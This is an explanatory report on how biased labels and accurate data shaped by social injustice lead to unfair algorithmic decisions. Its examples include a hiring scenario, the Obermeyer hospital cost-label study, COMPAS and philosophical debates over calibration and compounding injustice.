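# Measurement Bias and Social Inequity as Two Sources of Injustice in Algorithmic Decisions

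## What are the two ways injustice gets into the data?

Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or bail. These models work from records of past cases, so past injustice can affect people who apply today. Sometimes the records are wrong about some people, as when a prejudiced manager gave good workers poor ratings and the model reproduces them. Accurate records may also describe the results of injustice, as when workers lack a skill because nobody would train them. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman stated this distinction most clearly in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). The distinction matters in practice because more accurate data would help with the wrong ratings but, as Hellman points out, would do nothing about the missing training.

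### How a model comes to repeat its labels

An employer who wants to predict which applicants will do a job well might gather records of past workers. Each record has features, such as schooling, experience and test results, and a label, which is the recorded value the model has to predict. Here the label is a manager's rating of "good" or "not good". In training, a computer searches for the rule that predicts the labels from the features with the fewest mistakes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually hold back part of the data, check the finished rule against the labels of the held-back cases, and choose a threshold if the rule produces a probability and the user needs a yes or a no. The employer then applies the rule to applicants, who have features but no label yet.

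Nothing in this routine checks the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls them the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. Testing on held-back data is no safeguard, since those labels come from the same managers. The outcome of interest to the employer is whether a person can do the job, and a rating is only a manager's judgment of that. In some fields the label nearly matches the outcome. A bank, for example, wants to know whether borrowers repay, and its own books record whether they did. Elsewhere the outcome is too complex or too well hidden to record, so developers use a proxy label. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests as a proxy for crime, a diagnosis for an illness and a grade average for success as a student. One much-discussed hospital algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need.

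### Wrong records and right ones

Hellman uses the term "accuracy-affecting injustice" for cases where injustice makes the data wrong. In her example, an employer measures success on the job by managers' performance reviews, and the managers rate women and minority employees below white men who work equally well. A model fitted to those reviews will contain a false link between sex and skill. She uses "nonaccuracy-affecting injustice" for cases where the data correctly record traits that injustice helped to produce. If politicians unjustly underfund schools in poor neighbourhoods, some children there will be less prepared for work, and an accurate record of what they have achieved will show it.

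Hellman admits that her names for the two are not elegant, so this report uses the plainer terms measurement bias and social inequity. Measurement bias is a systematic gap between the label and the outcome of interest that is larger for one group or skewed against it. Social inequity is a real difference between groups in the outcome of interest that unjust conditions helped to cause and that the data record correctly.

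Measurement bias and social inequity can produce the same data. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 past workers from group A and 1,000 from group B, and managers rated 500 of the A workers and 300 of the B workers good. Two different histories could explain these figures. In world M (for mismeasurement), 500 workers in B were good, just as in A, but the managers wrongly rated 200 of them as not good. In world I (for inequity), the managers rated everyone correctly, and only 300 workers in B were good because group B was denied the training that group A received.

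| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on record | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated good by managers (both worlds) | 500 | 300 |
| Actually good, world M | 500 | 500 |
| Good but marked down, world M | 0 | 200 |
| Actually good, world I | 500 | 300 |
| Good but marked down, world I | 0 | 0 |

The employer sees only the ratings. If the workers' features are also the same in both worlds, training produces the same model. Its forecasts for group B are too low in world M but right on average in world I.

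In Suresh and Guttag's notation, *Y* is the true outcome, *Ŷ* is the recorded label, and *t* is the process that turns *Y* into *Ŷ*. In world M, the two groups have the same *Y*, but *t* treats them differently. In world I, *Y* differs between the groups and *t* changes nothing, so *Ŷ* = *Y*. Mixtures are also possible, and probably common in real workplaces. If 400 workers in B were good and managers marked down 100 of them, the records would again show 300 good workers.

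### Errors of other kinds

Many labels are wrong without being biased, because an error is measurement bias only if it depends on the group. Suppose the managers in world I are merely careless and get one rating in ten wrong, whoever the worker is. In group A they mark down 50 good workers and mark up 50 of the others, so the number rated good stays at 500. In group B they mark down 30 of the 300 good workers and mark up 70 of the remaining 700, so the number rated good rises to 340. Suresh and Guttag hold that purely random noise washes out, given enough data. That is slightly too optimistic for yes-or-no labels, since carelessness here shrinks a real gap of 200 to a recorded gap of 160. But these errors are still not measurement bias, because the managers are equally careless with both groups.

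An error can also depend on the group without anyone having done wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) give an example from lending in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more often through informal channels, so these measures leave out many of the loans that their members repaid. The error disadvantages one group, but it may arise only because people tend to use the records that are available. Statistically, this is measurement bias. Hellman would call it accuracy-affecting injustice only if injustice caused the error. She treats ordinary mistakes as routine, and errors that result from injustice as a subset of the errors in any dataset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, it is unsettled whether an innocent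 error that affects groups unequally is unfair at all or just bad data.

### When people are missing from the sample

A dataset can mislead even when every entry is correct, if the people in it are unrepresentative. The standard example is face analysis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, found that commercial classifiers misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The 2026 survey attributes this gap to training sets that developers built from the faces easiest to find.

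Hellman counts such sampling bias as accuracy-affecting injustice if injustice explains why people are missing from the data, and otherwise as ordinary error. That condition can be hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites researchers who traced some face recognition errors partly to the use of celebrity photographs as training data. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign that someone was female and did worse on women who wore less. One could blame this on an oversight or on unjust beauty standards.

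Sampling bias and biased labels both make predictions inaccurate, but collecting more data from the affected group can reduce only sampling bias. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings people gave them, and it favours men. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because the new records contain the same biased ratings. Likewise, data on another 10,000 workers from group B would not help the employer in world M.

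A model may need more data about small groups even when the sample mirrors the population perfectly. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, such a sample contains few of its members, and the model may be unreliable for them.

Hiring, lending and bail decisions share a further sampling problem. An employer has no ratings for the people it turned away, a bank cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have been arrested if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Developers typically leave such people out of the training data, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that treating the remaining cases as representative can distort the estimates. The two-world example avoids the problem by assuming that the 1,000 workers in each group resemble the applicants.

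### The distinction before and after Hellman

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the term "pre-existing bias" for bias that a computer system inherits from society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they traced it to social institutions, practices and attitudes, and distinguished it from bias that comes from technical constraints and bias that emerges in use. The term covers both worlds M and I, because the manager's prejudice is an attitude and the closed training scheme is institutional. It does not specify whether the inherited bias takes the form of a false record or a true one.

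Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. They define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, including both unrepresentative samples and faulty measurement. Societal bias can remain even when the data are representative and accurate. In their example, data from a perfect measure of crime would have no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including decisions about what to define as a crime.

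Suresh and Guttag similarly distinguished measurement bias from "historical bias", two of the six sources of harm in their framework. Historical bias can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling. They give the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women led 5 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. Results in that proportion would be accurate but might still be harmful. They are not wholly consistent, because their formulas place both biases in the step from the true outcome to the recorded label, and historical bias as they define it need not arise there.

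Hellman added the idea that both inaccurate and accurate data can reflect injustice. The statistician's category of bad data includes honest mistakes, so it gives no reason to group a false rating with a true record of poor schooling. Hellman argues that each can carry an earlier wrong into a new decision, and that this counts morally against the decision. She also expected accuracy-affecting injustice to decline as data collection improved, which would make injustice reflected in accurate data relatively more important. That seems optimistic where the defect lies in the choice of label rather than in careless collection. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* even calls measurement bias inevitable.

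The terminology is still unsettled. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists "social bias", "life bias" and "structural bias" as other names for historical bias. More seriously, writers who use similar categories classify the same data differently. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the debate about it usually takes rearrest as the label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classifies the use of rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending as measurement bias. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) classify the bias in the COMPAS data as social because, they argue, the sample of arrests is sound and nothing suggests biased coding. Yet their argument depends on rearrest being a poor measure of reoffending.

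Much of this disagreement goes away once one specifies what the data are meant to measure. The COMPAS data may be an accurate record of arrests, but they are a skewed record of crime, which the courts want to predict, if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The same holds for the invented employer, whose files in world M are a flawless record of what managers wrote. Whether a dataset shows measurement bias or social inequity therefore always depends on the outcome of interest, and anyone classifying a dataset has to name that outcome first.

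### Four measures of a model's treatment of groups

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. In world I, the base rate of good workers is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For instance, among workers who score 90 per cent, nine in ten should turn out to be good in both group A and group B.

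Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), is the requirement that false positive rates and false negative rates be the same in each group. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among the people *without* the trait; in hiring, the share of unsuitable workers whom the model marks as good. The false negative rate is the share wrongly passed over among the people who have the trait. (The Stanford entry divides the false positives by everyone flagged, which gives a different quantity, usually called the false discovery rate.)

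Demographic parity requires only that the same share of each group be selected, and takes no account of the outcome.

Calibration and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ. Calibrated scores must average to each group's base rate, so the group with the lower base rate gets lower scores on average. Unless the predictions are perfect, part of this gap is between people in the two groups who have the same true outcome. Adjusting the scores to remove that part of the gap would make the same score correspond to different probabilities in the two groups.

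Suppose, for example, that in world I a calibrated test sorts workers into a high pool, where 90 per cent are good, and a low pool, where 10 per cent are. The base rates fix the sizes of the pools: 500 high and 500 low in group A, 250 high and 750 low in group B. If the employer selects the high pool, it passes over 50 of A's 500 good workers (10 per cent) and 75 of B's 300 (25 per cent). It wrongly selects 10 per cent of the unsuitable workers in A and under 4 per cent of those in B. Demographic parity also fails, since the employer selects half of group A and a quarter of group B.

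Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if two groups have different base rates, no imperfect test can be calibrated in both and also give the same average score to the good members of each group and the same average score to the rest. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *g* the average score of its good members and *u* the average score of the rest. Calibration implies *p* = *pg* + (1 − *p*)*u*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *u*/(1 − *g*). If *g* and *u* are the same in both groups, then *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, in which case *g* is 1 and *u* is 0. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a closely related result for scores with a cut-off.

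Both proofs responded to a public dispute over COMPAS. The news site ProPublica had correctly reported in 2016 that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. COMPAS's makers replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants.

Auditors normally compute calibration and equalised odds by treating the recorded label as the truth. A model that reproduced the managers' ratings exactly would therefore pass an audit on both, with no errors in either group. That result would be correct in world I, but in world M the same model misses 200 of the 500 good workers in B, a false negative rate of 40 per cent against zero in A, and the audit does not detect these errors. Demographic parity does show a gap, 50 per cent in A against 30 in B, but the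 gap is the same in both worlds.

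## How does a biased label make decisions unjust?

In world M, prejudiced managers marked down 200 good workers in group B. These ratings affect new applicants because an applicant's score estimates the share of similar past workers whom managers rated good. If managers rated too few of group B's workers good, an applicant who resembles those workers gets too low a score, even though nobody has ever misjudged her in person.

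### The gap between label and outcome

Let *Y* be the outcome of interest, *Y′* the label, *X* a person's features and *G* the person's group. The employer wants to know E[*Y* | *X*, *G*], the average outcome among people in group *G* with features *X*. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability of a yes. A model trained on the labels estimates E[*Y′* | *X*, *G*] instead, and it underrates people by the difference:

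*d*(*X*, *G*) = E[*Y* | *X*, *G*] − E[*Y′* | *X*, *G*]

If *d* is the same for everyone, the scores are wrong but the applicants are in the right order. If *d* is larger in group B, an applicant from B ranks below an applicant from A who has the same real prospects.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, describe the gap with two error rates for each group. Let *m* be the share of people with the outcome whose label is wrongly "no", and *f* the share of people without it whose label is wrongly "yes". Labels are biased if either rate differs between groups. Suppose the errors depend only on the group and the true outcome, and let *p* be a person's real probability of having the outcome. Then

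E[*Y′* | *X*, *G*] = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

In world M, *m* is 40 per cent in group B (200 of 500) and zero in A, and *f* is zero in both. An applicant from B with an 80 per cent chance of being good therefore scores 48 per cent and ranks below an applicant from A with a 50 per cent chance, who scores 50 per cent. If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 50 per cent, applicants from A need a 50 per cent chance of being good, while applicants from B need about 83 per cent.

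Undeserved good ratings for group A do similar damage when places are limited. Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and gave wrong labels to 40 per cent of the qualified people in the minority and 20 per cent of the unqualified people in the majority, with 5 per cent errors elsewhere. By the formula above, a person with an even chance of being qualified would score 57.5 per cent in the majority and 32.5 per cent in the minority. A single linear model fitted to everyone tended to reject qualified members of the minority and accept unqualified members of the majority. The majority also supplied 70 per cent of the data, and different features distinguished qualified people in each group, so the labels were not the only cause.

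Removing the group from the features does not reliably prevent this. A model that has only *X* estimates E[*Y′* | *X*], which averages over the two groups. If *X* carried no information about group, every applicant in world M with an 80 per cent chance would score 64 per cent, and group B would lose no places. But features such as a postcode, a school or a past salary usually carry some. The better they predict group, the closer the scores come to 80 and 48 per cent.

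Adding group membership as an input does not help either, because the model then learns more exactly how far the label undercounts cases in each group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with a model that uses a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed the patient with diabetes. Some patients have undiagnosed diabetes that only a blood test would show. When these patients are counted as diabetic, the model's scores are too low for every group, especially for black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

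Extra features can even make predictions of the outcome worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares a simple model that uses *X* with a fuller one that also uses a feature *Z*, both trained on the label *Y′*. It proves that the simple model predicts the outcome at least as well if the fuller model is linear in *Z* and, among people with the same *X*, *Z* goes up with the label but down with the outcome, or the reverse.

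Their main example concerns arrests, but medical costs can work the same way. Suppose two patients cost the same last year, but one lives far from any clinic. Distance discourages visits, so that patient was probably the sicker of the two and will probably be sicker next year too. But distance will also hold down that patient's costs next year. Including distance in a model therefore makes it better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need. More information would generally help if the labels differed from the outcome only by independent noise.

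### Why the usual tests miss the fault

Records held back for testing carry the same biased labels, so the model that does best on them is the one that reproduces the average labels exactly, bias included. Such a test also penalises improvement. In world M, a perfect judge of group B would pick out all 500 good workers, and the test would count 200 of those choices as mistakes. Developers who relied on such a test would also keep distance from a clinic as an input to the medical model.

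Fairness checks that use the same labels have the same weakness, as the audit in world M showed. Li and colleagues warn that developers who correct a model against biased labels can get misleadingly good test results and unknowingly make the bias worse. Nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, as *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out, so someone has to find a better measure of the outcome of interest. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend plotting that measure against the model's score, separately for each group. People with the same score should do equally well on the measure, whatever their group.

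### The hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, but places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

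Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

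At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier long-term studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

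The score was calibrated for cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same; in the top 5 per cent, black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The score could not also be calibrated for illness, because black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have changed this, because when a black and a white patient had the same expected cost, the black patient was usually sicker.

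The bias is visible only when one compares equally sick patients. On average, black patients had higher costs than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and slightly higher scores. They also made up 19.2 per cent of the people in the programme but only 11.9 per cent of the sample, so an auditor who checked only for demographic parity might have concluded that the programme favoured them. But black patients were also much sicker. They had an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, a difference of 58 per cent, while their costs were only 12 per cent higher.

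Several causes probably contributed to the lower spending. Travel, work and childcare can keep poorer patients away from doctors even when they have insurance. Doctors may also treat black patients differently. Many black patients distrust the health system, and some studies trace this distrust to the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was black. The spending pattern fits these explanations, since black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

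To estimate how many places the disparity affected, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation measures the size of the disparity but does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody could fully know in advance.

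For a more realistic comparison, the team trained three models of its own that differed only in their labels. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
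| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group, though a developer might have thought it unimportant because all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well.

The doctors who saw the original scores corrected very little of the bias in them. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, 18.3 per cent of those enrolled would have been black, which is statistically indistinguishable from the actual 19.2 per cent. Enrolling the patients predicted to be sickest within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

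A count of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges that patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and that a hospital has no blood pressure reading for someone who never comes in. The barriers that lowered black patients' costs probably also lowered their number of recorded diagnoses. If so, the real gap in illness was larger than the one the study measured.

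### What happened to the algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the maker on a new label that combined health with cost. With the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

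The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators named it that October in a letter to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold it as Impact Pro. Government Technology reported in *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) that the regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

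That was true, but it answered the criticism only if hospitals wanted to know cost. The programme did aim partly to save money, but total cost was a poor guide to possible savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in savings would have had more reason to predict avoidable cost. In the team's experiment, predicting avoidable cost selected about 50% more black patients than predicting total cost did.

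In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many algorithms that predict cost were still sold as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He gave no count for either. He added that the same fault disadvantages poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who also get less care than they need. Obermeyer has a stake in the subject because he co-founded a company that runs a free service for evaluating medical algorithms.

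Some newer tools use other labels. In *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events*, Goetschius, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested for race and sex bias in a model that scores Medicare patients monthly on their risk of an avoidable hospital event. This label is closer to need than total cost is, but a hospital can record such an event only if the patient gets there.

### How labels become biased

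Cost is a convenient stand-in for illness because it is available in many datasets and, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, needs no cleaning. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. One reason is that the label can be wrong even when every entry is correct. An insurer can record costs to the cent, but cost is still the wrong label for a hospital that wants to know how ill its patients are. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* distinguishes this problem from that of a label that is meant to measure the right thing but measures it less accurately for one group.

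Another example is the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly all emergency departments in the United States use to rank arriving patients. It combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a forecast of the resources the patient will use. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* reports that equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources depending on their race and insurance. For the Playbook, emergency doctors and nurses at one large academic hospital named the conditions they would least want to miss. Patient records showed that the index had caught these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in black ones. The Playbook also draws on work with dozens of organisations, where a badly chosen label was by far the most common cause of bias, though those organisations were not a random sample.

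Some labels record the opinions of people who may be prejudiced, like the managers in world M. Li and colleagues cite a study in which annotators hired online disproportionately labelled Twitter posts in African American English as toxic, although speakers of the dialect did not understand them that way. A moderation system trained on those labels would tend to remove harmless posts. Experts can also produce biased labels without being prejudiced. The *Playbook* describes radiologists who grade arthritis from X-rays of the knee and miss causes of pain that affect underserved patients. Even outcomes that seem objective may be unreliable. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) mentions systematic distortion in suicide rates.

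Unequal access to a service can bias any record that the service creates. A diabetes diagnosis requires an appointment, a test and a doctor who orders it, so people who see doctors less often are more likely to have the disease without the label. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a health label may record a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease. Models that predict missed appointments have a similar problem. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose not to come, but its records also count patients who could not get there.

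Unequal surveillance harms the group with the more complete records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding in different neighbourhoods. Police issued tickets at different rates even where the amount of speeding was the same, and arrests raise the same problem. In the formula, *m* is higher where police watch less, because more speeding drivers go unrecorded. Being missing from the records hurts people when a high score brings extra medical care, but it helps them when a high score brings a penalty, and the burden then falls on those whom the police watch more closely.

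### Why this is unjust as well as inaccurate

Every imperfect test turns away some people who deserved a place. In world I, even the calibrated test passed over 75 good workers in group B. People harmed by a biased label have a stronger complaint. The employer wants whoever is most likely to do the job well, and by that standard the applicant with an 80 per cent chance should rank above the one with a 50 per cent chance. The biased label ranks her below him because of her group. She can object by asking the employer to apply its own standard to her, without relying on a theory of how equal society should be or a claim to compensation for past wrongs.

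If the employer calls this bad luck, she can also reply that biased labels tend to produce errors against the same group at any given score. Errors from unbiased labels can make a score too low for one person and too high for another, but they do not consistently favour either group. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* says black patients faced a "higher bar" because they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

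In the hospital case, the error also came from earlier unfairness. Black patients had received less care than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm then treated their low costs as evidence that they needed less care. Obermeyer fears the same will happen with software insurers use to decide claims. If staff unjustly refused some patients' claims in the past, a model trained on their decisions will keep refusing such claims, and on a much larger scale.

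A biased label can make decisions unjust without anyone intending it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the mechanism particularly pernicious because it can arise from reasonable choices. Correcting the label does not have to conflict with the decision-maker's aims. In their experiment, the patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had more of the illness that the programme was meant to treat, and more of them were black.

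The complaint depends on the decision-maker's standard. If a hospital announced that it would help the patients who would cost the most, its cost records would be accurate for that purpose, but black patients would still lose places to healthier white patients. Those black patients could no longer object that the hospital had misapplied its standard, and would have to argue that the standard itself was unjust.

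## How can a decision based on accurate data be unjust?

In world I, the ratings are correct, and group B has fewer good workers only because it lacked training. If the employer rejects an untrained applicant from B, she cannot say that it misread her record or misapplied its standard. Any complaint she has needs a different basis, and philosophers disagree about what that basis is.

### Good workers with low scores

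Suppose 600 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs, and a test gives each of them a score of 0.8 or 0.2. The test is calibrated, so in both groups 80 per cent of those who score 0.8 would do the job well, as would 20 per cent of those who score 0.2. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only one sixth of group B does. This means 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would do the job well, the same base rates as in world I. The employer hires everyone who scores 0.8.

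| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Score 0.8 (hired) | 300 | 100 |
| Good workers among them | 240 | 80 |
| Score 0.2 (rejected) | 300 | 500 |
| Good workers among them | 60 | 100 |
| All good workers | 300 | 180 |
| Share of good workers hired | 80% | 44% |

Every label here is correct, and a score means the same thing in both groups. Yet a good worker from A has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job, while an equally good worker from B has a 44 per cent chance. The employer also hires 20 per cent of unsuitable applicants from A and about 5 per cent of those from B.

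The good workers in B do badly because most of them look like people who would fail at the job, judging by the evidence the test uses. David Gray Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so the reliable ones among them have trouble showing that they are reliable. A woman in a poor neighbourhood may be very likely to repay a loan, but her address counts against her because her neighbours default more often than most people.

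A more accurate test narrows the gap between the groups in the share of good workers it misses. The sharper test in the earlier example missed 10 per cent of the good workers in A and 25 per cent of those in B, while this one misses 20 and 56 per cent. A perfect test would miss nobody, but an employer using it would still hire 300 people from A and only 180 from B, because the lack of training has left 120 more people in B unable to do the job well. Better tests therefore help good workers who have low scores, but not people who never had the chance to learn the job.

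### Whether the scores themselves are unfair

One could respond that nothing in the table is unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria, including demographic parity and the two halves of equalised odds. He concludes that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction. Calibration may be necessary because people would be treated differently based on their group if the same score were stronger evidence for one group than for another.

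Hedden's argument imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports that chance as the score and ignores which room the person is in. Nobody could make a better forecast. Suppose that half the coins in room A have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half have a 10 per cent chance, while in room B the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. If the algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half, it will miss 10 per cent of the heads in room A and 40 per cent in room B. Hedden argues that the algorithm is plainly fair, so unequal error rates cannot by themselves make a prediction unfair. He allows that they may be evidence of unfairness.

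The example is a good objection to defining fairness as equalised odds. It does less to show that calibration is enough for fairness, which Hedden does not claim. Suppose groups A and B live in separate districts, and an employer gives applicants calibrated scores based on district alone, 0.5 for everyone from A's district and 0.3 for everyone from B's. With a cut-off of 0.5, the employer hires every applicant from A and none from B, not even B's best workers.

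Calibration also does not guarantee that a score means the same for everyone. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the other groups people belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, among the people in group B who score 0.8, nine in ten of the women might be good workers, but only seven in ten of the men. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not even necessary for fairness, because people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

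No one made the coins in room B less predictable by mistreating them, which may be another relevant difference between coins and people. Such background facts are central for the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) that a model itself can be open to criticism if it performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, whatever anyone does with its predictions. As the Stanford entry summarises their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. On this view, an employer should not settle for finding 44 per cent of B's good workers if it could identify more of them with, say, a paid trial shift.

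How far this applies depends on how we measure performance. The two-score test is right about 480 of the 600 applicants in each group, so its overall accuracy is 80 per cent in both. To see that it performs worse for B, we have to look at the good workers separately. A perfect test would fully satisfy Lazar and Stone's condition and still reject everyone whom injustice had left without the skill. To show that rejecting these untrained applicants is unjust, we need an argument about the decision. Hedden leaves room for one, because he holds that people can use a perfectly fair prediction unfairly.

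### Making an earlier wrong worse

Hellman argues that a decision based on accurate data can be unjust. In her main example, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely than other women to die while a policy is in force. Leaving does not remove the danger, since abusers are especially likely to kill women who leave. An insurer that sets prices by risk will therefore charge Amy more. Its figures are correct, but Amy has to pay a higher price because of abuse she has already suffered.

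Hellman says the insurer compounds the injustice. She requires that the actor take the earlier injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting, and that the action deepen or extend the harm. She chose the word because a compound is a mixture and to compound a problem is to make it worse. Amy's higher bill results from both what her abuser did and what the insurer decided, and it adds a financial loss to her injuries.

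Making a victim of injustice worse off does not by itself compound the injustice. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, by the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2021), recounts an example from Hellman's earlier work in which an entrepreneur opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business worsens the effects of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the weakness it caused, was a reason for opening there.

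Most decisions rely on past injustice less directly than the insurer's does. Hellman's second case is Aliyah, who went to a bad school because the authorities distributed money unjustly, and who lacks the skills that many employers want. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about her school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, though it bears less responsibility than the state. The employer chooses its criteria and how much each counts, knowing that schooling in its society is unjustly unequal. Her principle must cover such indirect cases to apply to many algorithms, because few models use a record of someone's mistreatment as an input. Models more often use test results, incomes and debts, which mistreatment may have affected.

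In Hellman's third case, Darnell wants a loan to buy a house, but he earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him as a black man. The lender knows that judging people by income excludes many black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. The system selects credit history, health and marital status. Hellman invented this list as an illustration, but each item could easily reflect the same discrimination. Low pay or predatory lending may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination harms people's health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. She thinks discrimination would often affect more realistic substitutes too, such as rent payments or education. A system could perhaps find predictors that discrimination has affected less, but only if its developers designed it to look for them.

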